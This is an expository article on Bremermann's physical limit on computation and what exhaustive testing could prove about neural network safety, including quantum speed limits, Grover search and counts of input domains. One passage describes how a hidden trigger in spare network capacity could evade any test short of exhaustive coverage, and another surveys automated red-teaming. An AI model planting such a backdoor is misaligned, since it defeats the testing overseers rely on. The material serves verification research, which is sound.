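# Bremermann's limit and the exhaustive testing of neural networks

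## What exhaustive testing would prove about a neural network

Bremermann's limit is a conjectured maximum rate at which a gram of matter can process information. The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann (1962) derived it from quantum theory and relativity in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*. He calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than about 10^93 bits. A problem that requires more processing than this is called transcomputational.

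Exhaustive testing can be a problem of this sort. It means running a system on every possible input and checking each result, which could in principle establish with certainty that the system never misbehaves. Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chat assistants, often have far more than 10^93 possible inputs. Whether this makes it impossible to show that such a network is safe depends on what a test proves and on what "safe" means.

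### A network as a function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each number in a layer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, plus a constant, passed through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Reluplex*, an early method for proving properties of networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write the rule for layer i as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_{i−1} holds the values of the previous layer, W_i the weights and B_i the constants. The last layer, which usually leaves out the ReLU, produces the output.

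A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights don't change after training, so the network is a fixed function that gives the same output numbers for the same input numbers.

A chat model is also a function, provided that two sources of variation in its answers are controlled. The first is a random draw. Software cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the same question can get different answers. A tester can deal with the draw by counting the random seed as part of the input, or by treating the probabilities as the output.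 The second source is the servers. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services still vary at "temperature 0", the setting at which the software always takes the most probable token. This variation needs an engineering fix.

### Three kinds of claim

One bad behaviour a chat model could show is giving a user a working recipe for a nerve agent. The input domain, the set of inputs that a claim covers, is every prompt up to the model's maximum length. One might make three different claims about this model.

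Testing can prove that a failure exists, meaning that some prompt gets the model to output the recipe. One such prompt is enough, and anyone with access to the same model can rerun it.

A frequency claim is that failures are rarer than some stated rate, such as one prompt in a million. The claim is meaningless without a specified distribution of prompts, because the failure rate among ordinary users' prompts could differ vastly from the rate among prompts written by people trying to elicit a failure.

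The claim that no prompt in the domain produces the recipe is universal, and researchers who verify networks work with claims of this form. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the task as determining whether ∀z ∈ X, P(F, z) holds, where F is the network, X is the set of inputs and P is the desired property. One counterexample refutes the claim, so it is equivalent to saying that no failure exists.

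People easily mistake a claim about how often a model fails for a claim that it never fails. If the domain held a trillion equally likely prompts and one in a billion produced a nerve agent recipe, a thousand prompts would still produce it. That rate would be acceptable for a misspelt street name, but a malicious user who finds just one of the thousand prompts can post the recipe online. A rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what a user who is searching for such a prompt will find. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, and the prompts behave like independent draws, the harm rate is below about 1 in 174 with 95 percent confidence. This is still only a claim about frequency, and a fairly weak one for a catastrophic harm.

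### Why trying every input would settle all three

An exhaustive test on a finite domain produces a complete table of inputs, outputs and verdicts. The table shows whether the network fails on any input in the domain. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs on which it fails gives the exact failure rate. The same table can be used to calculate this rate for any probability distribution over the domain.

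The tester still needs a reliable way to judge each output. Recognizing a nerve agent recipe takes knowledge of chemistry, and a judge that missed subtle recipes would make the whole table unreliable. The deployed system also has to be the one that was tested. Neither condition depends on how the network arrives at its outputs, so the table would be just as conclusive whether the network used a neat algorithm or a jumble of unrelated special cases.

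No smaller set of tests has this property. If the tester has checked every prompt except one and found nothing, the recorded outputs fit a function that prints the recipe on the last prompt as well as they fit a harmless one. To rule out the harmful function, the tester needs a reason beyond the test results, such as that the network is smooth or simple, or that its training could not have produced such an exception.

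*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) makes this precise. It fixes a class of functions to which the unknown function might belong. A set of labelled examples is a certificate if every function in the class that fits the examples agrees with the unknown function on the whole domain. Labelled examples covering the whole domain are always a certificate, but how much smaller a certificate can be depends strongly on the assumed class. The clearest case is threshold circuits, simplified relatives of neural networks in which each gate switches on when a weighted sum reaches a threshold. For circuits with n binary inputs and a given budget of gates, some functions have certificates whose size grows only polynomially with n. If the class is enlarged to allow one more gate, every function in the original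 class needs exponentially many examples.

The spare gate can detect one particular input pattern and override the output there, leaving the circuit's other outputs unchanged. If the pattern specifies all n inputs, there are 2^n possible deceptive circuits, and each example can expose only one of them, so the certificate has to contain all 2^n examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for a formal model of transformers, the architecture behind most chat models, where the spare capacity is one extra attention head and six extra coordinates. Networks with billions of weights presumably have that much spare capacity, so a tester who wants to rule out a hidden trigger of this kind needs an argument other than lack of capacity.

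### What testers do instead

Nobody tests a chat model on every possible input. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs on which a system behaves badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its main advantage over benchmarks, which are standardised tests, is that a red team can adapt its inputs to the system being tested. Part of this work is now automated. In the usual arrangement, described in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), an attack model writes probing prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model evaluates the answers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming, or on the criteria for assessing it.

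Enumeration treats all inputs alike, whereas a red team tests the inputs it expects to cause failures, bases each attempt on the result of the last, and stops when time or money runs out. This is a sensible way to prove that failures exist, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates red-teaming as empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities.

When a red team finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the team may have lacked skill, access or time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating the absence of identified risks as evidence that the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. Testing every input would remove this doubt, provided the judge is sound.

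### Dijkstra's multiplier

Computer scientists faced this problem long before chat models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that the multiplication circuit in his university's computer was correct. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit integers, so the number of possible multiplications was finite, at 2^54, but trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years.

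Dijkstra added that the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. The developer of a chat model is in the same position, and some users also choose prompts to make the model fail.

Dijkstra stated a famous corollary of this: program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His "never" rests on the 10,000 years that exhaustive testing would take, not on a law of logic, but people usually quote the sentence without the arithmetic. Hillel Wayne, a writer on software, points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by testing them all.

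Dijkstra's estimate of 10,000 years no longer applies. A processor that performs 10^13 multiplications per second, which current graphics chips can manage, would finish all 2^54 (about 1.8 × 10^16) multiplications in half an hour. His estimate depended on the speed of one machine. Showing that a test will stay out of reach requires a limit that no future hardware can exceed, and Bremermann's conjecture is a candidate.

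Dijkstra proposed to stop treating the circuit as a black box, because a tester who uses only its inputs and outputs can only sample its behaviour. He called this "taking the structure of the mechanism into account", and it did not depend on faster hardware. A white-box method does the same for a neural network by reading the weights as well. Katz and colleagues give a toy example with one input, two ReLU nodes and one output, in which the output always equals the input. A black-box tester could try numbers forever without proving that. A tester who reads the weights can see that the network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x). If x is positive, the second term is zero and the result is x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the result is again x. At zero both terms are zero, which completes a proof for infinitely many inputs.

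### The argument from Bremermann's limit

Put together, the physics and the testing theory suggest the following argument.

1. Physics caps computation at about 10^93 bits, even for a computer with the Earth's mass running for the Earth's age.
2. Each test costs at least one bit of processing.
3. Real input domains have more than 10^93 members.
4. So exhaustive testing of a real network is impossible.
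5. So universal safety claims about a real network cannot rest on tests.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, but its parts have appeared before. Bremermann used steps 1 to 4 himself for a different task, finding the best setting of n yes-or-no variables by trying all 2^n. He argued that if each possibility takes at least one bit of processing, 300 variables are already too many. (Strictly, 2^300 is about a five-hundredth of 10^93, and the count passes the ceiling at 309 variables.) *Security practices in AI development* (2025) moves from step 4 to step 5 without the physics. It argues by analogy with software testing that tests for unsafe capabilities cannot secure full coverage. It also argues, partly from known attacks on tested models, that repeated rounds of safety training and red-teaming cannot provide dependable guarantees.

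Steps 1 to 3 are open to question because the cap is a conjecture, the computation a test requires depends on what counts as processing, and the size of the domain depends on which inputs the claim covers. If all three steps hold, step 4 follows by arithmetic.

Step 5 follows from step 4 only with a further premise, that tests can support a universal claim only if they cover every input. This premise is false in general. For example, a function of 100 pixel values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, has more than 10^240 possible inputs, far beyond the limit. But if the tester knows that the output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, 101 well-chosen tests reveal all the weights and the constant, and simple arithmetic then gives the largest output that any image can produce. Together with the known structure, these tests can therefore support the universal claim that the output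 never exceeds some threshold.

Dijkstra described this possibility in the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, where one studies a mechanism's internal structure until one is convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Nobody has a fact about chat models as convenient as "the output is a weighted sum", so step 5 might still be true of them. If it is, the reason would be that the needed structure is missing or too hard to find, which a count of inputs cannot establish. Bremermann did not take his limit as a reason to give up on large problems either. He wrote that sheer quantity of processing would not solve them, and so "we must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks".

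## How the limit of 10^93 bits is derived and how firm it is

The argument against exhaustive testing starts from a physical limit that Bremermann derived in a few lines. He presented it as a conjecture because his reasoning did not "penetrate all the ramifications of the problem". Physicists have since found a mistake in the derivation and a way to repair it. The repaired version gives nearly the same number but rests on an assumption that some quantum computers would violate.

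### Bremermann's derivation

A machine can act on information only if something physical represents it. Bremermann called this a marker, a word he borrowed from John von Neumann. Examples are a hole in a paper tape and a magnetised spot on a magnetic tape. A marker with n possible states holds at most log2 n bits.

Bremermann used energy levels as his markers. Suppose a computer has a total energy E_max for its markers, and its instruments can distinguish two energies only if they differ by at least ΔE. One marker that uses the whole range has n = E_max/ΔE levels above zero, so it holds log2(n + 1) bits. Splitting the energy among several markers stores more bits. If n is 8, a single marker holds about 3.2 bits, while two markers that each get half the energy hold a total of about 4.6 bits. Eight markers, each either empty or holding one unit ΔE, hold 8 bits. The maximum is therefore one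 bit per ΔE, or E_max/ΔE bits in all.

Einstein's E = mc^2 caps the energy. A self-contained computer of mass m, power supply included, cannot put more than mc^2 into its markers. For the smallest distinguishable energy, Bremermann used Heisenberg's uncertainty relation in the form ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant and Δt is the duration of the measurement. A receiver that spends a time Δt on its reading needs energy units of at least h/Δt, so it can read at most (mc^2/h)Δt bits in that time. The maximum rate is then

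mc^2/h bits per second.

Faster readings do not help, because halving Δt doubles the energy required per bit and so halves the number of markers. Working in grams, centimetres and seconds, Bremermann rounded c^2 up to 10^21 and took h as 6.6 × 10^−27. This gives 1.5 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, which he rounded up to 2 × 10^47. The unrounded constants give 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, or 1.36 × 10^50 per kilogram.

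Bremermann himself noticed a possible conflict with Claude Shannon's formula, which says that a noisy channel of bandwidth ν carries ν log2(1 + S/N) bits per second, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If ν is mc^2/h, the formula gives Bremermann's rate only when signal and noise are equally strong, and a stronger signal would carry more. To reconcile the two, he interpreted N as noise from quantum fluctuations, but he did not pursue the question further.

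### From one gram to the Earth

Bremermann put the Earth's mass at just under 6 × 10^27 grams and its age at up to 10^10 years, or about 3.1 × 10^17 seconds. Multiplying these by his rate of 2 × 10^47 bits per gram per second gives 3.8 × 10^92 bits, which he reported as "about 10^93". With today's figures for the Earth's mass (5.97 × 10^24 kilograms) and age (4.54 billion years) and the unrounded rate, the product is 1.2 × 10^92.

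Bremermann pointed out that the estimate is generous. It assumes that the computer's whole mass is used for the markers, with none left for the apparatus that reads them. It also ignores the redundancy that accurate arithmetic requires.

Bremermann defined processing n bits as transmitting n bits over channels inside the machine, such as the wires between the memory and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit also counts as a channel, from its inputs to its outputs. The limit of 10^93 bits therefore covers all the bits transmitted inside the machine, and testing a single input can use a great many of them.

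This definition matters for his case of 300 yes-or-no variables, whose 2 × 10^90 settings would stay under the limit if each took only one bit. A machine that sends all 300 values to its arithmetic unit for every setting moves 300 bits per setting, or 6 × 10^92 in total, which is more than the limit of 3.8 × 10^92 that his inputs give before rounding. His conclusion was therefore about right, though a machine that changed only one variable between settings could move fewer bits.

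His other examples are so large that this accounting makes no difference. He quoted an estimate of 10^120 for the possible move sequences in chess, and a mosaic of 100 × 100 black or white cells has 2^10,000 patterns, about 10^3000. He concluded that, as a matter of principle, the computers of his day were already "about as fast as they ever will be". This is an exaggeration for mid-sized problems. A 1962 machine that tried a million settings a second could test every setting of about 45 binary variables in a year, compared with 308 variables for the Earth-sized computer at one bit per setting. Neither machine could test all the mosaic's patterns. Bremermann called instead for tricks, including heuristics, his word for any method that removes unpromising possibilities from a search.

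Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, credits the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby with first stressing the limit's significance for the study of systems. Ashby used it to argue that some early strategies for machine pattern recognition were physically impossible. The index to his journal has a page titled *Bremermann's limit* that lists two applications. In 1965 he wrote that nobody can select one item from more than 10^(10^47). In 1966 he wrote that nobody can study an arbitrary relation whose "cylindrance" is above 270. Cylindrance was his word for the number of variables one must consider together because the relation does not break down into smaller ones.

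The two numbers differ so much because they measure different tasks. Specifying one item out of N takes only log2 N bits, so 10^47 bits are enough to pick one item from a list of 2^(10^47). An arbitrary relation among 270 binary variables is a table with 2^270 entries, about 2 × 10^81, and studying it means going through the table. Exhaustive testing is the second kind of task. The usual example is a circuit with 309 binary inputs and one output, which has 2^309 input combinations, or 1.04 × 10^93. If each test takes one bit, testing them all exceeds the limit of 10^93 bits, while a circuit with 308 inputs has half as many combinations and stays below it.

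### The mistake and its repair

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, reports three criticisms of Bremermann's work. Two of them are that it overlooked degeneracy and that it overlooked nonlinear effects in communication. Degeneracy means that several distinct states can have the same energy, so a count of energy levels can miss some of the states available as markers.

The third criticism is the most serious because it concerns the uncertainty relation itself. Bremermann took the relation to mean that a short measurement of energy must be imprecise. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed that this is false. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had already given the relation a sound meaning in 1945, as a limit on how quickly a system can change (Deffner and Campbell, 2017, *Quantum speed limits*). A quantum state with an energy spread of ΔE needs a time of at least h/(4ΔE)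 to reach an orthogonal state, which a measurement can distinguish from the first with certainty.

The spread is a poor basis for a ceiling, because it can be infinite even when the average energy is finite. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, found a bound that uses the average energy instead, and the proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies E_n, whose weights p_n add up to one. Each component rotates at a speed proportional to its energy, so the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

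S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ), with ħ = h/2π.

The overlap is 1 at the start and 0 once the state has become orthogonal to the original. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to each term of the real part gives

Re S(t) ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ) + (2/π) Im S(t),

where E is the average energy, measured from the lowest energy the system can have. When the overlap is zero, its real and imaginary parts both vanish. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t is at least πħ/(2E), which equals h/(4E).

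Lloyd treats each elementary logical operation as a step to an orthogonal state, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. For one kilogram, with all its mass counted as energy, this is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's rate in bits per second. Dividing the work among N processors does not change the total, because each gets 1/N of the energy and runs N times slower. An Earth-mass computer running for the Earth's age would perform 4.6 × 10^92 operations, so the repaired derivation gives a total close to the original 10^93.

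Real machines fall far short of this rate. Lloyd notes that an ordinary laptop uses billions of electrons to register a single bit, and that almost all its energy is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computation. Deffner and Campbell add that only an equal combination of two energy levels reaches both the Mandelstam-Tamm and the Margolus-Levitin limits. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that "faithful" states, which include matter in thermal equilibrium, can never reach the Margolus-Levitin limit.

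The ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of very roughly 10^53 kilograms, and at Lloyd's rate it could have performed about 10^121 operations since the Big Bang. This agrees with *Transcomputational Problems* (Lipton and Regan, 2015), which states that adding less than 30 to the exponent of 10^93 exceeds the scale of the known universe. Since 10^30 is about 2^100, multiplying the limit by 10^30 would allow only about 100 more binary inputs, and a circuit with 409 would be out of reach even for a computer made of all this matter.

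Gorelik raises a different objection, which applies to serial processors, which perform one operation after another. An operation on a processor of size L takes at least L/c, since no signal travels faster than light. The processor also has to be larger than about GM/c^2, where G is the gravitational constant and M its mass, or it collapses into a black hole. Combining these conditions with Bremermann's gives a minimum time of about 10^−43 seconds per operation whatever the mass, so at most about 10^43 operations per second. In exhaustive testing, separate processors can share the inputs because the tests are independent, so Gorelik's correction does not change the total.

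### Whether energy limits speed at all

The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach a new orthogonal state. This limits computation only if every operation requires reaching one, and Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructs a quantum computer whose operations do not all require it.

The computer has a register that holds the calculation and a clock whose position tracks how many gates, or elementary operations, have been applied to the register. Jordan starts the clock in a wave packet, a combination of many positions about as wide as the number of gates G in the whole calculation, and lets the packet drift forward. When it drifts by one position, the calculation advances by one gate in every component of the packet, but the new packet overlaps almost entirely with the old one. The packet has to drift by its own width, about G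 positions, before it is orthogonal to the original. Jordan adds idle steps before and after the real gates, so that none of the real gates have been applied at the start and, with high probability, all of them have been applied at the end. The computer performs G gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is.

In the basic version, the average energy falls as 1/G^2 while the clock speed falls only as 1/G. The number of gates per second for a given energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not bound the speed of computation.

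This does not prove that computers can be arbitrarily fast. In the basic version, the clock slows down as G grows, and in a refined version its speed stays constant. Making the clock ever faster at a fixed energy would require strengthening the interactions between the parts by a factor of G or more. Jordan leaves open whether any design achieves unlimited speed with interactions of bounded strength, and thinks the universe is unlikely to permit unlimited speed.

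Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, objects that Jordan's comparison "could be unfair". Jordan's construction simulates a quantum circuit but is not a complete algorithm, and nobody knows whether it allows energy-efficient error correction. Jordan also lists tolerance of noise and faulty parts as an open question. But Sinitsyn agrees that operations need not end in orthogonal states, and gives a simpler example using a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit.

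In Sinitsyn's task, a computer reads a long string of zeros and ones, then names a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the count of ones is divided by 2n. A classical counter has to move to a new distinguishable state each time it reads a one. Sinitsyn's qubit turns by an angle of π/n, which is 1/n of the half turn needed to reach an orthogonal state and takes 1/n of the time at the same field strength. The remainders 0 and n leave the qubit pointing in opposite directions, so a single measurement at the end rules one of them out. The intermediate states can't be reliably distinguished, but the task doesn't require reading them. Small errors in the angle add up over a long string, so the method requires very precise control.

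### Assumptions that restore a ceiling

The gate rate is again limited if every gate has to produce an orthogonal state. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, proves that under this assumption the rate can grow at most in proportion to the power, defined as the computer's energy divided by its running time. If the computer's states are classical in a certain technical sense, the rate grows only as the square root of the power. Jordan notes that each logic gate in a classical computer brings the system to an orthogonal state, so Lloyd's figure still applies to the conventional digital hardware that testers use today.

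The theorem also requires that the laws governing the system do not change with time. Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, points out that it provably fails for systems driven by time-varying controls, such as standard quantum gates. Bremermann's insistence on a self-contained machine helps meet this condition, because if the mass includes the power supply and the controls, nothing outside the machine is driving it.

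Jordan's own suggestion is to limit the density of qubits and the speed of signals. With ρ qubits per unit of volume and signals travelling at speed v, a gate on two neighbouring qubits takes at least about ρ^(−1/3)/v. Nasr likewise writes that the limit that matters for large systems comes from locality, the finite speed at which one part can affect another.

For ordinary matter this ceiling is lower than Bremermann's. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms. If each atom holds one qubit, neighbouring qubits are 10^−10 metres apart, and signals travel at the speed of light, a gate takes at least 3 × 10^−19 seconds. If every atom operated for the Earth's whole age, the total would be about 4 × 10^85 operations. A computer made of something denser than atoms could perform more. Jordan suggests that the most fundamental limit on density may be the Bekenstein bound, which limits a region to about 10^69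 bits per square metre of its surface. But Jordan doubts that one can derive a clock speed from this bound, because the notion of location may become subtle where quantum gravity matters.

A noisy computer also needs resources for error correction. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) include these in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, though they still use Lloyd's bound on operations and do not address Jordan's objection. If each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, the computer has to remove about ε log(1/ε) bits of disorder per operation, so it needs a supply of blank bits that grows with the length of the calculation.

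The ceilings differ by many orders of magnitude, but the number of binary inputs that exceeds them varies much less:

| Basis of the ceiling | Total | Binary inputs that exceed it, at one bit or operation per test |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's rounded figure | 10^93 bits | 309 |
| The same formula, modern constants | 1.2 × 10^92 bits | 306 |
| Lloyd's rate, Earth | 4.6 × 10^92 operations | 308 |
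| One qubit per atom, signals at light speed, Earth | about 4 × 10^85 operations | about 285 |
| Lloyd's rate, observable universe | about 10^121 operations | about 400 |

Each extra binary input doubles the number of tests, so if the ceiling is wrong by a factor of a million, the threshold moves by only 20 inputs, or roughly one token of a chat prompt. A domain with thousands of binary inputs is too large to test exhaustively under any of these figures. However, there is no proof that such a ceiling holds for every possible machine, including quantum computers like Jordan's.

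### Quantum search

The argument against exhaustive testing also assumes that each test requires processing at least one bit. A quantum computer can avoid this requirement with an algorithm Lov Grover published in 1996, which searches N candidates in about √N steps.

Suppose exactly one of N inputs makes a network fail. The computer starts with an equal combination of all N inputs, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The square of an input's amplitude is the probability that a measurement yields that input. Each step begins by running the test on the whole combination, which reverses the sign of the failing input's amplitude. The computer then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which at first raises the failing input's amplitude by about 2/√N per step. After about (π/4)√N steps, the amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly yields the failing input. For a million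 inputs this takes about 785 steps, whereas trying them one by one takes 500,000 tests on average. If suitably repeated searches find nothing, the tester can be as confident as desired that no input fails, even without a table of results.

This speed-up is the best possible for a black-box search, where the computer can learn about the candidates only by running the test. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that any such quantum search needs on the order of √N steps. The computer's quantum state is spread over N candidates, so the amplitude on a typical candidate is only about 1/√N. If the network fails on that candidate, one run of the test can change the state by only about that much compared with a network that has no failures. It takes about √N runs for the difference to become large enough to detect.

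With 10^93 operations, a quantum computer could therefore search up to (10^93)^2 = 10^186 candidates, which raises the threshold from 309 binary inputs to 618. This counts each search step as one operation. But each step includes a run of the whole network, and if that takes 10^12 operations, the number of candidates falls to 10^162.

The figure of 10^186 also assumes that all the steps happen one after another, which matters because Grover's algorithm gains little from parallel machines. If k machines share N candidates, each still needs about √(N/k) steps, so a hundred machines are only ten times faster than one. Under Gorelik's limit of 10^43 operations per second, one processor could take about 10^60 steps in the Earth's lifetime and so search 10^120 candidates. A total of 10^93 operations is enough for 10^33 such processors, which together could search 10^153 candidates, or all the combinations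 of about 508 binary inputs. Quantum search therefore weakens the argument considerably for small domains but hardly at all for domains with thousands of binary inputs.

### Why the limit on processing is not a limit on problems

A limit on processing makes a problem unsolvable only if every method of solving it would exceed that limit. Lipton and Regan discuss why Bremermann's limit "is not a limit", and quantum computing is the only one of their reasons that involves physics.

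Changing the algorithm can greatly reduce the computation a problem requires. Testing whether a 200-digit number is prime by trying possible divisors would mean going up to about 10^100, which is transcomputational. Modern primality tests use facts about prime numbers instead, and take a fraction of a second. Lipton and Regan also retell a story from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, about his first program, which was meant to find a path for a knight that visits every square of a chessboard by trying every possible move at each step. Before starting it, he worked out that it would take about 10^25 years.

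One can also accept a different answer, such as a solution that is close to the best one. A tester does this by settling for a bound on the failure rate when a proof that no failure exists is out of reach. Or one can restrict the problem to cases with special structure. Lipton and Regan mention matrices that are mostly zeros and graphs that one can draw without crossing lines. The weighted sum of 100 pixels from the previous section is another such case, and a network with 300 ReLUs may be one too, since a verifier may not have to visit all 2^300 activation patterns.

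Some problems resist every general method. Lipton and Regan cite a result of Larry Stockmeyer about a certain class of logical formulas. Any circuit that correctly decides all such formulas of up to 640 characters must have more gates than the observable universe has atoms. They point out that a small program might still decide every formula that anyone will ever write down, because people could not write down all the formulas of that length either.

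## Counting a network's inputs against the limit

A network that takes n numbers, each with k possible values, has k^n possible inputs. Because n is in the exponent, even a small network can have more than 10^93 inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^n, or 10^(5n), prompts of n tokens, so there are 10^90 prompts of 18 tokens and 10^95 prompts of 19.

| Input domain | Calculation | Number of inputs |
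|---|---|---|
| 309 binary inputs | 2^309 | 1.04 × 10^93 |
| 39 pixels of 8 bits each | 256^39 | 8.3 × 10^93 |
| 19 tokens | 100,000^19 | 10^95 |
| 10 numbers of 32 bits each | (2^32)^10 | 2.1 × 10^96 |
| 28 × 28 greyscale images | 256^784 | about 10^1888 |
| Images within 8 brightness levels of one 32 × 32 colour image | 17^3072 | about 10^3780 |
| 224 × 224 colour images | 256^150,528 | about 10^362,507 |
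| Prompts of a million tokens | 100,000^1,000,000 | 10^5,000,000 |

The first four rows give the shortest input of each kind that passes the limit. Nineteen tokens are about 14 English words, so many everyday questions to a chat model are long enough. Vocabulary size changes the threshold only slightly, from 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000 to 18 for one of 200,000. An image of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in a standard training set, passes the limit before the end of its second row of pixels.

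It doesn't help much to test only whether a classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs slightly from a particular photograph. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If each value can move up or down by at most 8 levels out of 256, it has 17 settings, or somewhat fewer if it starts near black or full brightness. Such changes are hard to see, but there are about 10^3780 combinations of them. Allowing a change of only one level still leaves 3^3072, or about 10^1466.

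### How much the physics matters

The threshold of 19 tokens assumes that each test processes one bit, but running a large model moves far more bits, all of which count towards the limit. Kimi K2.6, a chat model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, so reading them all once moves 4 × 10^12 bits.

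Suppose each test processes 10^13 bits, which leaves some room for intermediate results. The limit then allows 10^80 tests, enough for every prompt of 16 tokens. At one bit per test, it would allow every prompt of 18 tokens. A server can read the weights once for a whole batch of prompts. In Epoch AI's model of one type of server, output stops rising with batch size at about 870 simultaneous users. Even if batching cut all the processing per test by a factor of 870, the limit would allow just under 10^83 tests, still enough for only 16 tokens.

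More computation or a faster search method increases the prompt length that can be tested exhaustively by similarly small amounts. At one operation per test, the roughly 10^120 operations available to the observable universe are enough to test every prompt of 24 tokens. An ideal quantum search using the Earth's 10^93 operations could cover every prompt of 37 tokens.

Cryptography uses a similar calculation, with secret keys as the inputs. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, takes a budget of 10^122 operations, or about 2^406, and concludes that the whole universe could not search all combinations of 500 bits, even as a quantum computer. This is true of a machine that tries the combinations one by one, but a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about 2^250 steps, well within that budget. A prompt of about 30 tokens corresponds to 500 bits.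 A page of text has several hundred tokens, so none of these machines could search every possible page.

### The ceiling set by existing chips

Existing computers are far slower than the limit allows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (Cottier, *Largest AI Data Center*, 2026). Twenty million of them could perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second, or 1.2 × 10^30 in a year.

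This figure is generous for the end of 2025, because it counts chips that nobody had installed yet and assumes that every chip always runs at its peak. Epoch AI roughly estimates the chips in operation at 16 million H100-equivalents. Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, which changes the number of binary inputs that can be tested exhaustively by only one.

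The number of operations in a test depends on the model. Each weight in use takes two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. A chat model that uses 50 billion weights for each token therefore needs about 10^11 operations per token, plus a little for attention when the prompt is short. When prompts begin with the same tokens, the model can store its intermediate results for the shared part and reuse them. A tester who works through all the three-token prompts in order therefore computes little more than one new token per prompt.

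At this rate, the world's AI chips could run the model on all 10^15 three-token prompts in about 42 minutes. The 10^20 four-token prompts would take 8 years, and the five-token prompts 800,000 years. A smaller chat model with a billion weights needs one-fiftieth of the computation, so the chips could finish its four-token prompts in about two months.

Networks that don't process language can be far smaller. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) trained networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The larger one has seven hidden layers of 100 units each and about 61,000 weights, so each run takes about 122,000 operations. The chips could run it about 10^25 times in a year, enough to test every combination of 83 binary inputs.

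| Ceiling | Number of tests | Binary inputs covered | Tokens covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum search, Earth-mass computer | 10^186 | 617 | 37 |
| Observable universe, one operation per test | 10^120 | 398 | 24 |
| Earth-mass computer, one bit per test | 10^93 | 308 | 18 |
| Earth-mass computer, 10^13 bits per test | 10^80 | 265 | 16 |
| AI chips for a year, collision-avoidance network | 10^25 | 83 | (takes no tokens) |
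| AI chips for a year, 1 billion weights | 6 × 10^20 | 69 | 4 |
| AI chips for a year, 50 billion weights | 1.2 × 10^19 | 63 | 3 |

The last two rows count a single predicted token as a test, but a dangerous answer may be hundreds of tokens long. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce about 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That is 20 million answers per second. If a tester varied three tokens of an 8,000-token prompt and ran every version from scratch, the chips would need about 19 months to answer them all. With 128,000 tokens of input, they would need more than 60 years.

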